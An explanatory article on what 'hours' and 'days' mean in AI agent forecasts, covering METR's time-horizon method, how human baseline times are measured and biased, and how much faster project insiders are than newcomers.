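# What "Hours" and "Days" Mean in AI Agent Forecasts: Human Baseline Time, Real Work Duration and Agent Running Time

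## What are the four durations, and what is a time horizon?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a command line or a web browser, so that it can carry out a task in many steps with little human help. Developers, researchers and forecasters often describe an agent's ability in units of time, such as "an hour's work", "a day's work" or, in forecasts, "a month's work". People use these units for several different quantities, which can differ a hundredfold for the same job.

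In this invented example, a company's program crashes on certain files, and someone has to find and fix the cause. A skilled contractor who has never seen the code needs 10 hours. The maintainer, who looks after the program every day, needs 1 hour. The company merges the fix (accepts it into the program) 6 days after work on it began. An AI agent given the same instructions runs for 25 minutes and produces a working fix.

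### The four durations

The contractor's 10 hours are the *baseline time*, the human completion time that a benchmark assigns to a task. A benchmark is a standard set of test tasks. Its makers usually pay skilled people, called *baseliners*, to attempt each task and time them. Where they have no usable timing, they use expert estimates. Baseliners know the type of work but usually know nothing about the project.

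The maintainer's hour is the *in-context time*, the working time that someone already familiar with the project needs for the same task. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines context as information that experienced employees use but that the task description leaves out and most outside experts lack. In the paper's example, also a bug, a maintainer can guess the cause from earlier bugs in the same package, knows where in the code to look, and knows whether the organisation would prefer a quick patch or a thorough repair.

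The 6 days are the *calendar duration*, the time from the start of the work to its acceptance, including nights, waiting, review and time spent on other things. The maintainer spent one of those 144 hours on the fix.

The agent's 25 minutes are its *agent wall-clock time*, the time that passes while it works. When several agents run at once, their total running time is longer than the wall-clock time. For example, four agents running side by side for two hours take two hours of wall-clock time and eight hours of total running time. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures total running time in *agent-workdays* of eight hours each, and gives a figure of 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday for the company's research organisation in mid-August 2026.

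Whether an agent that completes this fix can do "a day's work" depends on which duration is used. By baseline time it can, since 10 hours is more than a working day. By in-context time it has done an hour's work, and by calendar duration most of a week's. The agent itself ran for less than half an hour. The longest of these durations is about 350 times the shortest.

These durations are easy to confuse because one document may use two of them. *Research acceleration* reports agent running time in workdays but sorts tasks by how long a human would take, so its "4-8 hour tasks" are tasks estimated to take a person 4-8 hours. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* sorts users' requests by whether a person would need more than 30 minutes, one hour, four hours or eight hours to complete them, and also reports how many hours of agent work the heaviest users run in a day.

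### METR's time horizon

Many forecasts of agent ability start from a number called the time horizon, published by METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a research non-profit that tests what AI systems can do. Kwa, West and most of their co-authors worked there. METR's chart plots each model's time horizon against its release date. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR first released the chart in March 2025 and added new models one by one until May 2026.

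Richard Ngo's *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023) had already suggested rating machines by human time. It proposed the term "t-AGI" for a system that, on most cognitive tasks, beats most human experts who have time t for the task. Kwa and colleagues made the general idea measurable on a fixed set of tasks.

An agent's *time horizon* is the baseline time of the tasks that it should complete with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. To find it, METR gives the agent a suite of 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and none takes longer than 30 hours. The agent attempts each task several times, and every attempt counts as a success or a failure. METR then fits a curve to the results:

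P(success) = sigmoid(b × (log2 horizon − log2 task time))

The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−x), turns any number x into a probability. Base-2 logarithms count doublings, so the difference inside the brackets is the number of times the task time must double to reach the horizon. If the task is exactly as long as the horizon, the difference is zero and the sigmoid gives the agent a 50% chance of success. The slope b sets how fast the chance of success falls each time the task time doubles.

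Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 4 hours and a slope of b = 0.6. An 8-hour task is one doubling beyond the horizon, so the agent's chance of success is sigmoid(−0.6), or 35%. Its chance is 65% on a 2-hour task and 92% on a 15-minute task. The sigmoid reaches 0.8 when its input is the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.386, and dividing by 0.6 gives 2.31 doublings. The agent's 80% horizon is therefore 2.31 doublings below 4 hours, which is 240 / 2^2.31, or about 48 minutes.

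That fivefold gap is typical. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. A steeper curve would narrow the gap. With b = 1, for example, the agent's 80% horizon would be 92 minutes.

Checking such calculations against METR's own publications requires attention to the base of the logarithm. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) uses natural logarithms and a slope β, and gives the 80% horizon as the 50% horizon times (1/4)^(1/β). The curve is the same, but β is b divided by the natural logarithm of 2, or about 0.87 here. Zhao (2026) explains this conversion in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*. Using b, which is 0.6, in place of β in METR's formula would give an 80% horizon of 24 minutes, half the correct value.

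The 50% figure is an average across tasks near the agent's horizon, not its chance of success on each one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, OpenAI's GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on around a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 AI systems. In 83% of the pairings of a system with a task, every attempt ended the same way, compared with the roughly 60% they would expect if attempts were independent. Running the agent again after a failure will therefore succeed less often than it would if the agent had a 50% chance on every task.

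The curve is a convenient way to summarize results. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applies METR's method to a collection of mathematical programming problems, treats the fitted horizons as summaries that depend on the choice of human baseline and the kind of task, and makes no claim about how a model's reasoning breaks down. Because the curve has only two adjustable numbers, the horizon and the slope, a change at one end moves the other. In METR's 2026 analysis, the analyst altered the results of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although the altered results were strictly better than the real ones, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled to over 2 hours. This happened because the few failures on easy tasks had been flattening the whole curve, and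 removing them made it steeper.

An 80% horizon is therefore not an independent measurement, as Thomas Kwa, the original paper's first author, pointed out in a later note for METR. The formula also gives horizons at higher reliability levels, but they mean very little. For the agent in the example, it would put the 99% horizon at a little over one minute. Kwa estimates that a real measurement at 99% would need about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length, with almost no faulty tasks among them. Some tasks are worth automating only at 98% reliability or more, so an agent with a 4-hour horizon may be of no use on a half-hour task of that kind.

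### A measure of difficulty

The hours in a 4-hour horizon are human working time, used as a scale for how hard a task is. METR says the figure does not mean that the agent can work alone for four hours, and the agent's own running time does not enter the calculation. In the invented example, METR's method would record the contractor's 10 hours and the agent's success, and ignore the agent's 25 minutes. An agent that took five hours over the same fix would get the same credit, provided it stayed within the test's limits on time and on tokens, the chunks of text that models read and write.

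When agents complete a task, they are typically several times faster than people. METR says this is largely because agents take fewer actions, since they often write code in one go and have less to look up. METR does not publish exact running times because they vary greatly with the company serving the model and how the agent is set up. Kwa describes the time horizon as the amount of "serial human labor" that an agent can replace with a 50% success rate.

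In an AXRP interview, *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, Rein, another METR researcher, explained why METR measures difficulty in hours. Most benchmarks rank questions by how few people can answer them, and by that standard models had come to look like geniuses while still struggling with everyday tasks. METR wanted to separate difficulty from expertise. If everyone being timed already has the relevant training, the time they take should more closely reflect the number of steps a task requires.

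His interviewer, Daniel Filan, was not sure that this works. People who can multiply 67 by 34 on paper need a couple of minutes, and people who can solve a simple differential equation may need about as long, yet the second problem seems harder. Rein replied that the measure is meant to leave out background knowledge, though he called this speculative. That is fair as a statement of purpose, but it means that two tasks with the same baseline time can differ greatly in difficulty for a machine.

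Nguyen and Fithian measured this unevenness by estimating how hard each of the 228 tasks was for AI systems and comparing that with human time. Difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time over most of the range, but hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though each is a tenfold increase and covers the same distance on METR's chart. Nobody knows whether there are similar flat or steep stretches beyond 30 hours.

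Zhao shows that the data cannot support reading the curve as a survival curve. That reading would turn the horizon back into a stretch of agent time, as if an agent working through a task had even odds of having gone wrong by the fourth hour. Every task in the suite has one length, so the curve compares different tasks rather than following one task as it gets longer. With a slope like the one in the example, the same curve fits agents whose risk of failure rises, stays constant, or falls during a task.

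Zhao also tested whether the opening steps of a long task are as easy as the same steps on their own. The test gave an open model, Qwen3-8B, 100 chains of simple arithmetic, with eight attempts per chain at each length. When the chains stopped after 24 steps, 697 of 800 attempts got those steps right. When they continued to step 48, only 573 of 800 got the same first 24 right. The task is artificial and the model small, but the result is a counterexample to the idea that one can predict performance on a long task by combining results on short ones.

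### What counts as one task

METR defines a task as a coherent, self-contained unit of work that cannot be trivially split into independent pieces. Without this requirement, an agent could reach any time horizon by doing enough short tasks in a row. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people, or a thousand copies of an agent that works at human speed, could finish them all in an hour. METR treats searching ten million words of text for a few facts the same way, however long one reader would need.

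Its example of a genuinely long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. Extra workers do not help much, because the tenth hour of work depends on the previous nine.

The formula gives the agent with a 4-hour horizon a 77% chance of solving a one-hour problem, so it would solve about 770 of the thousand. For a single coherent task of 1,000 hours, the formula gives less than 1%, though this extrapolates far beyond the longest task in the suite. An agent with a short horizon could therefore still save someone hundreds of hours of paid work by solving many short problems.

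### Working hours and clock hours

Horizons longer than a few hours are usually given in days, weeks, months or years of working time. A day is 8 hours and a week is 40. Kwa and colleagues set a month at 167 hours because people cannot work around the clock, and a fair comparison has to allow for that. The figure is about a twelfth of 2,000 hours, the working year they use elsewhere in the paper to convert an engineer's annual salary to an hourly wage.

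| Unit | Working hours | Clock hours | Clock hours per working hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 8 | 24 | 3.0 |
| Week | 40 | 168 | 4.2 |
| Month | 167 | about 730 | 4.4 |
| Year | 2,000 | 8,760 | 4.4 |

A 16-hour horizon is thus two working days, or two thirds of a day on the clock. A week on the clock has 168 hours, almost the same as the 167 in a working month. An agent that runs nonstop for a week therefore logs about a working month of hours, but this alone is not evidence of a one-month horizon, because horizons are measured in a person's working hours.

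Even the working week is longer than any task in METR's suite, so a horizon of a week or more is an extrapolation. Longer horizons also have a less definite meaning, because METR's tasks are self-contained, whereas most work that takes people months involves other people. Kwa asks whether a three-year horizon would mean that an agent could replace someone on a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or that it could do the whole job with no feedback. He thinks the question has no right answer because no task in the suite involves going back and forth with a human.

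A month became the usual reference point for two reasons. Ngo had argued that a system that could outdo most knowledgeable people given a month of working hours would surpass humans at tasks such as writing large applications and founding companies. Kwa and colleagues added that new employees take roughly a month to complete enough onboarding to start being useful. An agent with a one-month horizon might therefore learn a project's context by itself and begin to close the gap between the contractor's 10 hours and the maintainer's one hour.

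## How is the human time for a benchmark task measured?

Whether researchers time baseliners or estimate task times, their choices affect how many hours long a horizon is. These choices matter most for the longest tasks, and any claim about multi-day work depends on those tasks.

### Who does the tasks, and under what conditions

The original 2025 suite drew on three sources. HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) supplied 97 tasks rated from one minute to 30 hours, such as fixing a bug in the input files of a physics simulation. RE-Bench supplied seven machine learning research problems. SWAA (Software Atomic Actions) supplied 66 single-step tasks that take seconds, such as picking the file most likely to contain a password. Time Horizon 1.1, the 228-task version that METR introduced in January 2026, draws on the same three sources.

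For HCAST tasks, METR hires outside professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, who have about five years of relevant experience on average. Most attended a university ranked in the world's top 100. The measured times depend on who is hired. Kwa points out in a later note for METR that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster.

Baseliners work in the same computer environment as the agents. According to METR, they generally get the same instructions and tools, and METR asks them to finish as quickly as possible. The instructions run from a sentence or two to a few paragraphs, and some tasks come with code, data or documentation. A program scores the result, and if the score is on a scale, the baseliner has to reach a set target. METR records screens and audio to prevent cheating, and throws out attempts that used forbidden AI tools.

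METR pays baseliners for up to 8 hours per task. According to Kwa and colleagues, baseliners earn one bonus for completing the task and another for being faster than other baseliners. About four people typically attempt each task.

### From attempts to a task time

METR then discards the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. The geometric mean of three numbers is the cube root of their product. Suppose four people attempt a task. Three succeed, in 2, 3 and 9 hours, the last an hour past the paid limit. The fourth gives up after 8 hours. The product of the successful times is 54, and its cube root is 3.8, so METR would record a 3.8-hour task. The arithmetic mean would be 14 / 3, or 4.7 hours.

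The geometric mean suits baseline times because they are roughly log-normal, which means that their logarithms follow a bell curve. Taking twice as long as usual is then about as common as taking half as long, and the arithmetic mean gives the slow attempts too much weight. Kwa and colleagues also found that the geometric mean predicts agents' success better. The choice is still a convention, and Kwa puts the increase from switching to the arithmetic mean at about 25% on average, close to the gap in the example.

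METR measures time differently for the other two parts of the suite. On RE-Bench the time is fixed in advance. Baseliners get 8 hours to score as high as they can, and METR rates every task at 8 hours. An agent succeeds if it matches the average score of people who worked for 7 to 9 hours. These baseliners could use AI tools, which may have raised the scores that agents have to match. For SWAA, METR employees answered the questions in a purpose-built web app. The usual set-up adds seconds or tens of seconds, which would badly distort the time for a two-second task, so the timer started after they had read the general instructions and stopped when they chose an answer.

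Human times on HCAST also include the time people spend getting oriented. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 attempts to see how people spent their time. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Although the tasks require little background, baseliners also spent over 25% of their time reminding themselves of things they half knew, such as how to set up port forwarding.

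A "10-minute task" may therefore contain only a few minutes of work on the problem itself. This could partly explain why Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty for AI systems hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. If a fixed overhead takes up much of the time on short tasks, differences in human time are a weaker measure of how hard the problems are. On a task of several hours, the same overhead is negligible.

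### What happens to failed attempts

Kwa and colleagues count 558 attempts on the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, of which only 286 succeeded. The success rate was often below 50% on the longer tasks. On the SWAA questions, which take seconds, 236 of 249 attempts succeeded.

The paper gives two reasons for leaving failures out. First, METR would have needed far more attempts to estimate how the chance of success on each task grows with time. Second, many of the failures seemed to have causes that do not apply to an AI model. Some people lacked the expertise for their task, and others stopped for no clear reason, perhaps because they were interrupted or got bored. The pay scheme made this worse, because a contractor stuck on a hard task could expect to earn more by making a quick guess, or giving up, and moving on to an easier one.

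Discarding failures can make a task seem shorter than it is, however, because the people who finish tend to be those who needed less time. Suppose a hypothetical task typically takes 10 hours, with about two thirds of people needing between 5 and 20. If everyone stops when the pay stops, at 8 hours, around 37% will finish, and the geometric mean of their times will be about 5 hours. The benchmark would then list a 10-hour task as a 5-hour one, and any agent that solved it would get credit for 5 hours. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this bias, and for this reason have less confidence in the ratings of their longer tasks, which they think may be too low.

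Survival analysis, a set of methods that medical researchers developed for trials that end while some patients are still alive, can include failed attempts in the estimate. It treats an 8-hour failure as evidence that the task would have taken that person more than 8 hours. In the first example, fitting a log-normal distribution to the three successes and the unfinished attempt raises the typical time from 3.8 hours to about 5.2. The adjustment depends on when people stop. If the fourth person had quit after one hour, the estimate would have stayed at about 3.8 hours, because all three successes took more than an hour.

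The method assumes that people who stopped would eventually have succeeded, and that the time they would have needed is unrelated to their decision to stop. These assumptions fail for people who lack the right expertise or quit because the task is going badly. Counting failures this way is therefore no more neutral than ignoring them, but it does correct an error whose direction is known.

### The baseliners' own time horizon

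Kwa and colleagues also calculated a time horizon for the human baseliners, fitting the same curve they used for AI models to people's success rates on tasks of different lengths, failures included. The result was about 1.5 hours, although on one natural reading of the term, a person given 8 hours should have a time horizon of 8 hours. This means the hired professionals had only an even chance of completing tasks that took successful people about an hour and a half.

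METR considers this figure artificially low, for the same reasons that led it to discard failed attempts. Rewarding people for abandoning hard tasks produces a low success rate on those tasks, even if the people could have completed them. Taken at face value, the figure would mean that AI systems overtook human professionals in the spring of 2025, because the same paper gives OpenAI's o3 a horizon of 110 minutes.

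*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues for using the human success rates despite these faults. METR uses the same 50% or 80% success threshold for agents at every task length, but people succeed less often on longer tasks, so the threshold becomes more demanding relative to human performance as horizons grow. Comparing agents with the baseliners' actual success rate at each length removes that problem. On this basis, the essay estimates that agents will reach human-level horizons in roughly 2026–2027, with substantial uncertainty.

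The essay is right about the fixed standard, but its alternative relies on the part of METR's data that the pay scheme distorted most. Some of the failures probably reflect real difficulty. For example, Kwa and colleagues accept that a few tasks may require guessing, which would make them hard for both people and models. The fair figure is probably between 1.5 and 8 hours. Narrowing this range would require new baselines under a pay scheme that gives people no reason to quit.

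Until then, a "4-hour task" is best read as one that took about 4 hours for the people who finished it. An agent that completes half of such tasks may match or outperform the professionals METR hired.

### How far the hours could be off

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a LessWrong post by ErnestScribbler from late November 2026, recalculated METR's horizons to allow for uncertainty in each task time. It accounts for failed attempts, averages based on only a few people, and the rough estimates METR used for tasks where no human succeeded.

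Including the failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%, so a published horizon of 4 hours would become 5.1 to 5.9 hours. Allowing for uncertainty in the human times widened the confidence intervals by 14%, which is modest given how wide they already were.

Horizons shifted much more when ErnestScribbler assumed that the task times were systematically wrong. An error as large as the usual spread between people moved horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so the true value of the 4-hour horizon could be anywhere from 1.7 to 9.2 hours. Random errors in individual tasks partly cancel, but if every task really takes 2.3 times as long as listed, every horizon should be 2.3 times as long too. Such an error could arise simply because METR's baseliners are faster or slower than the professionals a reader has in mind.

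Random errors in task time estimates make the 50% horizons of the best models too long. When some tasks rated at 20 hours really take 5, agents solve more "20-hour tasks" than they should. Success then appears to fall more slowly with task length than it does, and the fitted curve is too flat. A top model passes most of the suite, so its 50% point lies near or beyond the longest tasks, and a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. METR's 2026 analysis of modelling assumptions suggests that correcting for this might cut the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though the plausible range runs from no reduction to 60%. The same correction might raise 80% horizons by about 20%.

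Assuming the two corrections multiply, they nearly cancel for a leading model. A 30% cut combined with a 28% to 47% increase leaves between 90% and 103% of the original horizon. This is only slightly reassuring about the published figures, because the 30% is so uncertain.

Doubling times changed far less, by under 10% in every variation that ErnestScribbler tried. An error shared by all tasks doesn't affect them, because multiplying every horizon by the same number leaves the time between doublings unchanged. Errors that grow with task length can affect them, but the effect is small over the whole history of the chart. Horizons doubled more than 14 times between GPT-2 in 2019 (2 seconds) and Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026 (about 12 hours). If all the longest tasks were rated at twice their true length, correcting the error would remove one of those doublings.

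The same error matters much more over a short period. METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, at 4 hours 49 minutes, so Opus 4.6 was ahead by only 1.3 doublings. A twofold error confined to the tasks that separate the two models would account for most of that gain. Kwa credits a colleague, Tom Cunningham, with observing that METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025, because most of the longer tasks have no baselines.

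ErnestScribbler identified one such bias but could not test for it without more data from METR. If stronger baseliners took on the harder tasks, the times for those tasks are too short compared with the times for easy ones. Horizons measured with equally skilled people on every task would then have grown faster than the chart suggests.

### Estimated times

An estimated time comes from an expert's judgement or from a quality-assurance run, in which someone tries out the task without following the full baseline rules. METR also considers how long similar tasks took. In the original suite, 21 of 169 tasks (12%) had estimated times. For Time Horizon 1.1, Nguyen and Fithian put the share at 29%, or about 66 of the 228 tasks. These include tasks for which METR had timings but considered them invalid, for instance because too few people had succeeded.

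The estimates may be rough. In an online discussion, Alexander Barry, who has analysed the horizon data for METR, recalled being told how estimates compared with real timings for a set of tasks that had both. He recalled that only 60% of the estimates were within a factor of 3 of the baseliners' average. This figure is second-hand and covers only some of the tasks. If it holds more widely, a task estimated at 10 hours has a 40% chance of really taking less than 3 hours 20 minutes or more than 30 hours.

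Kwa and colleagues saw the effect of using estimated times when they applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from public software projects. Its human times are annotators' guesses at how long an engineer would need after spending a few hours getting to know the code. The horizons of the 2024 models doubled about every 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, compared with every 143 days on METR's own suite.

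The paper suggests that the gap comes from the annotators' guesses, which underestimated how long METR's contractors would take, most of all on the easiest problems. Weak models solve mainly easy problems, so their horizons came out too short. Strong models' horizons were less affected, so the line between the two became too steep. The two benchmarks also differ in other ways, so the guesses may not account for the whole gap. Still, the case shows that doubling times are robust only to errors that do not depend on task length, or that are small compared with the range of task lengths in the data.

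### Why long tasks are the weak point

The HCAST and RE-Bench attempts account for nearly all of the 2,529 hours of baselining in the original paper, since the other 249 attempts were at questions that take at most 30 seconds and add up to about two hours. The HCAST and RE-Bench attempts averaged 4.5 hours of paid work each, or nearly 9 hours per success when the time spent on failed attempts is included. Kwa calls both building and baselining tasks "super expensive" and says the team did the least work needed for a robust result.

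Longer tasks cost more to time because each attempt takes longer and a smaller share of attempts succeed. The limit on pay is also 8 hours, and someone who stops then cannot provide a time for a 20-hour task, so times for the longest tasks have to come mostly from other sources. As a result, METR has the fewest tasks, and the least reliable times, at the lengths where the newest models' time horizons fall. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a secondary source, reports that Time Horizon 1.1 raised the number of tasks of 8 hours or more from 14 to 31. Even 31 tasks are few for distinguishing a one-day horizon from a three-day one.

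METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the enlarged suite as already nearly saturated, meaning that the best models passed most of it, and called for longer tasks. The horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, or from most of a working day to more than a week and a half of work. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the 12 hours literally in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), citing the small number of very long tasks and the larger share of "guesstimated" times among them.

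In its modelling note, METR tried a partial remedy by counting every task longer than 8 hours as an 8-hour task. This lowered 50% horizons by 10% to 15%, which is small compared with the confidence interval. The exact ratings of the longest tasks were therefore a lesser problem at that stage than the shortage of tasks.

When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current suite. That warning covers any horizon of three working days or a week quoted from Time Horizon 1.1. The results look much the same whether a model's horizon is just above the suite's longest tasks or far above them, because the model passes nearly every task in either case.

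### Timing tasks that take weeks

METR's November 2026 update used a new suite, TH2, with much longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) covers human times in an appendix, "Difficulty Estimation and Baselining". For tasks this long, cost largely determines how many of the human times are estimated and how many are measured.

Timing 30 tasks of 40 hours each under the older procedure, with four full attempts per task, would take 4,800 hours of skilled work, almost twice the total for the original paper. If each task took one working month, the total would be about 20,000 hours, or ten working years. If half the attempts failed, as they did before, each task would have about two usable times. A benchmark maker who cannot pay for this has to time fewer people, time only parts of the work, or estimate the times.

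Human time can also be estimated from AI results. *BRIDGE* (2026) ranks tasks by how often various models solve them, then uses tasks with known human times to convert that ranking into hours. The conversion relies on the paper's finding that difficulty for models rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. This gives human time estimates for new tasks that no person has attempted. Horizons calculated this way double about every 6 months, close to METR's long-run result of about 7 months.

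The method is cheap and may work well for filling gaps within the range that people have timed. Beyond that range, it has to assume that the straight line continues. A flat stretch among week-long tasks, like the one Nguyen and Fithian found among short ones, would distort every inferred time above it. It is also somewhat circular to use AI success to estimate how long a task takes people, and then use that estimate to measure AI capability. If models are unusually good at one kind of long task, the method will list those tasks as short, and the measurement will not show the models' strength.

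Even with more money, long tasks would be hard to time because people become familiar with the project as they work. A baseliner is supposed to be new to the project, which stays roughly true over 8 hours. But someone who spends a month on one task learns the code and remembers which approaches failed, so they are hardly a newcomer by the third week. The recorded time combines slow early hours with faster later ones, and the mix depends on how much of the difficulty came from unfamiliarity.

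## How much faster is someone who already knows the work?

The most commonly quoted estimate is that newcomers take 5 to 18 times as long as insiders. It comes from a very small experiment in METR's original time horizon paper.

### Five issues from METR's own code

Kwa and colleagues took five issues from one of METR's internal code repositories. An issue is an entry in a project's list of bugs and wanted changes. METR staff had resolved these issues in their normal work, and the AI models had not seen the solutions in training. METR then asked its contract baseliners to do some of the same work. Graders marked each solution by hand as if it were a pull request, a proposed change that a project's maintainers can accept or reject.

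| Issue | Maintainer | Contractor | Contractor's score | Ratio | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 min | 81 min | 1 | 16.2 | 76 min |
| 8 | 20 min | 113 min | 0.25 | 5.7 | 93 min |
| 9, part 1 | 235 min | none | – | – | – |
| 9, part 2 | 5 min | 69 min (slightly different version) | 1 | 13.8 | 64 min |
| 10 | 20 min | none | – | – | – |
| 11 | 5 min | 93 min | 0.75 | 18.6 | 88 min |

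The factor of 5 to 18 comes from only four contractor times, and only two of those contractors got full marks. The contractor on issue 8 worked for almost two hours and earned a quarter of the marks. A proper fix would presumably have taken longer, so the lowest ratio is probably too low.

The simplest issue for the maintainers, Issue 11, asked for simple comments in 10 Python files. It took them less than five minutes, while the contractor needed over an hour and a half. Contractors often did not know the tools and methods the project used. They had to find out what DVC was (a tool for tracking versions of data) or remind themselves how bootstrapping works (a statistical method that resamples the data).

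METR also ran three AI agents on the issues, built on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. They did worse than the maintainers' times would predict, but about as well as the contractors' times would. The o1 agent had a horizon of 39 minutes. With the slope of 0.6 from the earlier example, the formula gives it an 86% chance of success on a 5-minute task and 32% on a 93-minute one. On issue 11, the agents failed in all 30 attempts. Even 32% looks too high, although the 30 failures are weaker evidence than they seem because repeated attempts at one task tend to end the same way. On another issue, the agents reliably added a missing step that creates a folder.

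Based on this, Kwa and colleagues suggested that time horizons better match the work of a person with little context. METR now tells readers to think of a 2-hour task as one that a new hire or freelance contractor could complete in 2 hours. It adds that an agent with an 8-hour horizon cannot necessarily do 8 hours of an established professional's daily work.

The sample is too small to show how large the gap typically is. It covers one repository at one organisation, with one contractor time per item. If one contractor's time can differ from the typical contractor's by a factor of 2.3, the usual spread in ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, then the ratio for a typical contractor could be anywhere from 7 to 37 when the measured ratio is 16. Small errors in the maintainers' times also change the ratio. If a "5-minute" fix really took 8 minutes, the ratio for issue 1 would drop from 16 to 10.

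Still, all four ratios are far above 1, and chance differences between people are unlikely to explain that. The experiment is decent evidence that insiders are much faster on jobs that take them a few minutes. It provides almost no evidence about longer jobs, because nobody timed a contractor on the one item that took a maintainer nearly four hours.

### What "context" includes

The contractors lacked several kinds of knowledge, and an organisation can hand some of these to an agent far more easily than others.

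Knowledge of *tools and methods* is the easiest kind for an agent, because it already has it. Kwa and colleagues saw that the models consistently knew the tools that puzzled the contractors, but struggled with the wider context of a real codebase. An agent and a contractor may therefore both need a long time horizon to resolve the same issue, but for different reasons.

An agent can read code much faster than a person can, but choosing what to read is difficult. *The Spec Growth Engine* (2026) reports that an agent given the whole repository confuses unrelated parts of the program and makes changes nobody asked for. The paper also cites research showing that models' output gets worse as their input grows. It proposes giving the agent only the files on the path to the relevant component, plus descriptions of the other parts that the component relies on. Someone must first map how the parts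 connect, which requires knowledge of the project.

*Earlier decisions* explain why the code is the way it is. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) recommends putting each one in a specification that the agent loads at the start of every session. Writing a decision down once saves reviewers from having to catch the same mistake repeatedly. A missing decision is harder to spot than a bad prompt, which produces a visibly wrong answer. An agent that lacks a past decision may write plausible code that reverses it, and the team may not find out for weeks.

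*Unwritten standards* help determine what counts as finished. When different maintainers marked the solutions for METR, their scores correlated at 88% to 91%, compared with 50% to 60% for contractors, which gives a rough idea of how far insiders share these standards. In a later METR trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), agents running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet often got the core of a change right but left out documentation or tests, or broke style rules. A team can write down most of these rules, but people often don't notice they have a standard until someone breaks it.

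*Plans and priorities* determine, for example, whether a quick patch is enough. They are scattered across chats, emails and meetings. Much of this information is already written down, or could be, but companies have security reasons not to give an agent all of it.

*Practised judgement*, such as a sense of where a certain kind of bug usually occurs, is the hardest to hand over. People build it through feedback. The engineers in *From Correctness to Collaboration* (2025) expected junior developers to absorb feedback and improve, but saw agents as static tools that need explicit, continuous guidance. Notes kept from earlier sessions can make up some of the difference.

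METR's trial suggests that this knowledge is valuable to the developers who have it. They had worked on their repositories for an average of 5 years, and they took 19% longer when they could use AI tools. The slowdown was greater on issues they knew better, and they reported that the AI did not use important tacit knowledge. The tools have since improved a great deal. In a February update, METR (2026) said AI was probably speeding developers up more than in early 2025, but called its data very weak evidence of how much.

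### How long newcomers take

Studies of onboarding, the process of bringing new staff into a project, give durations in months. A developer interviewed for *Effective team onboarding in Agile software development* (2019) felt confident after one month and in full control after two. Interviewees said that people with little or no work experience generally needed at least another month. One newcomer could do some easy tasks after a training session but needed about another month and a half before he or she could finish regular tasks, still with some help.

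Kwa and colleagues cite a wider range, from a few weeks to more than a year, and note that employees often start producing value midway. Onboarding also takes other people's time. Senior developers have reported that mentoring makes them less productive, according to the literature review *Software Solutions for Newcomers' Onboarding in Software Projects* (2024). Managers interviewed for *Charting a Path to Efficient Onboarding* (2024) complained about the time and staff that knowledge transfer requires.

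These figures are a poor guide to any single task, because they are recollections of when people felt settled, and newcomers do useful work before then. Two months is about 334 working hours, yet METR's contractors spent only 80 minutes longer on each task, on average, than the maintainers did. They had to learn only the small part of the repository that the fix involved. Longer tasks usually involve more of the project, so they should require more learning, up to the point where the newcomer knows about as much as the regular staff.

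AI may already be shortening onboarding. One developer quoted in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026) used to spend days on documents, code and knowledge-transfer sessions, and now uses AI to find out quickly what matters most. This is one person's impression, but if the experience is common, onboarding times from 2019 are too high an estimate for newcomers today.

### Does the gap shrink on longer tasks?

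Two simple models give very different answers. In the fixed-delay model, a newcomer spends L hours learning the project and then works as fast as an insider. If the insider needs T hours (the in-context time), the newcomer needs T + L hours, which is 1 + L/T times as long. In the proportional model, the newcomer is slower throughout and needs k × T hours, so the ratio is always k.

If the learning cost is 6 hours, a newcomer takes 7 hours to do a 1-hour task. With k set to 7, the models agree at that length but diverge quickly for longer tasks.

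| In-context time | Newcomer, fixed cost of 6 hours | Newcomer, always 7 times slower |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 7 hours (7×) | 7 hours |
| 8 hours | 14 hours (1.75×) | 56 hours |
| 40 hours | 46 hours (1.15×) | 280 hours |
| 167 hours | 173 hours (1.04×) | 1,169 hours |

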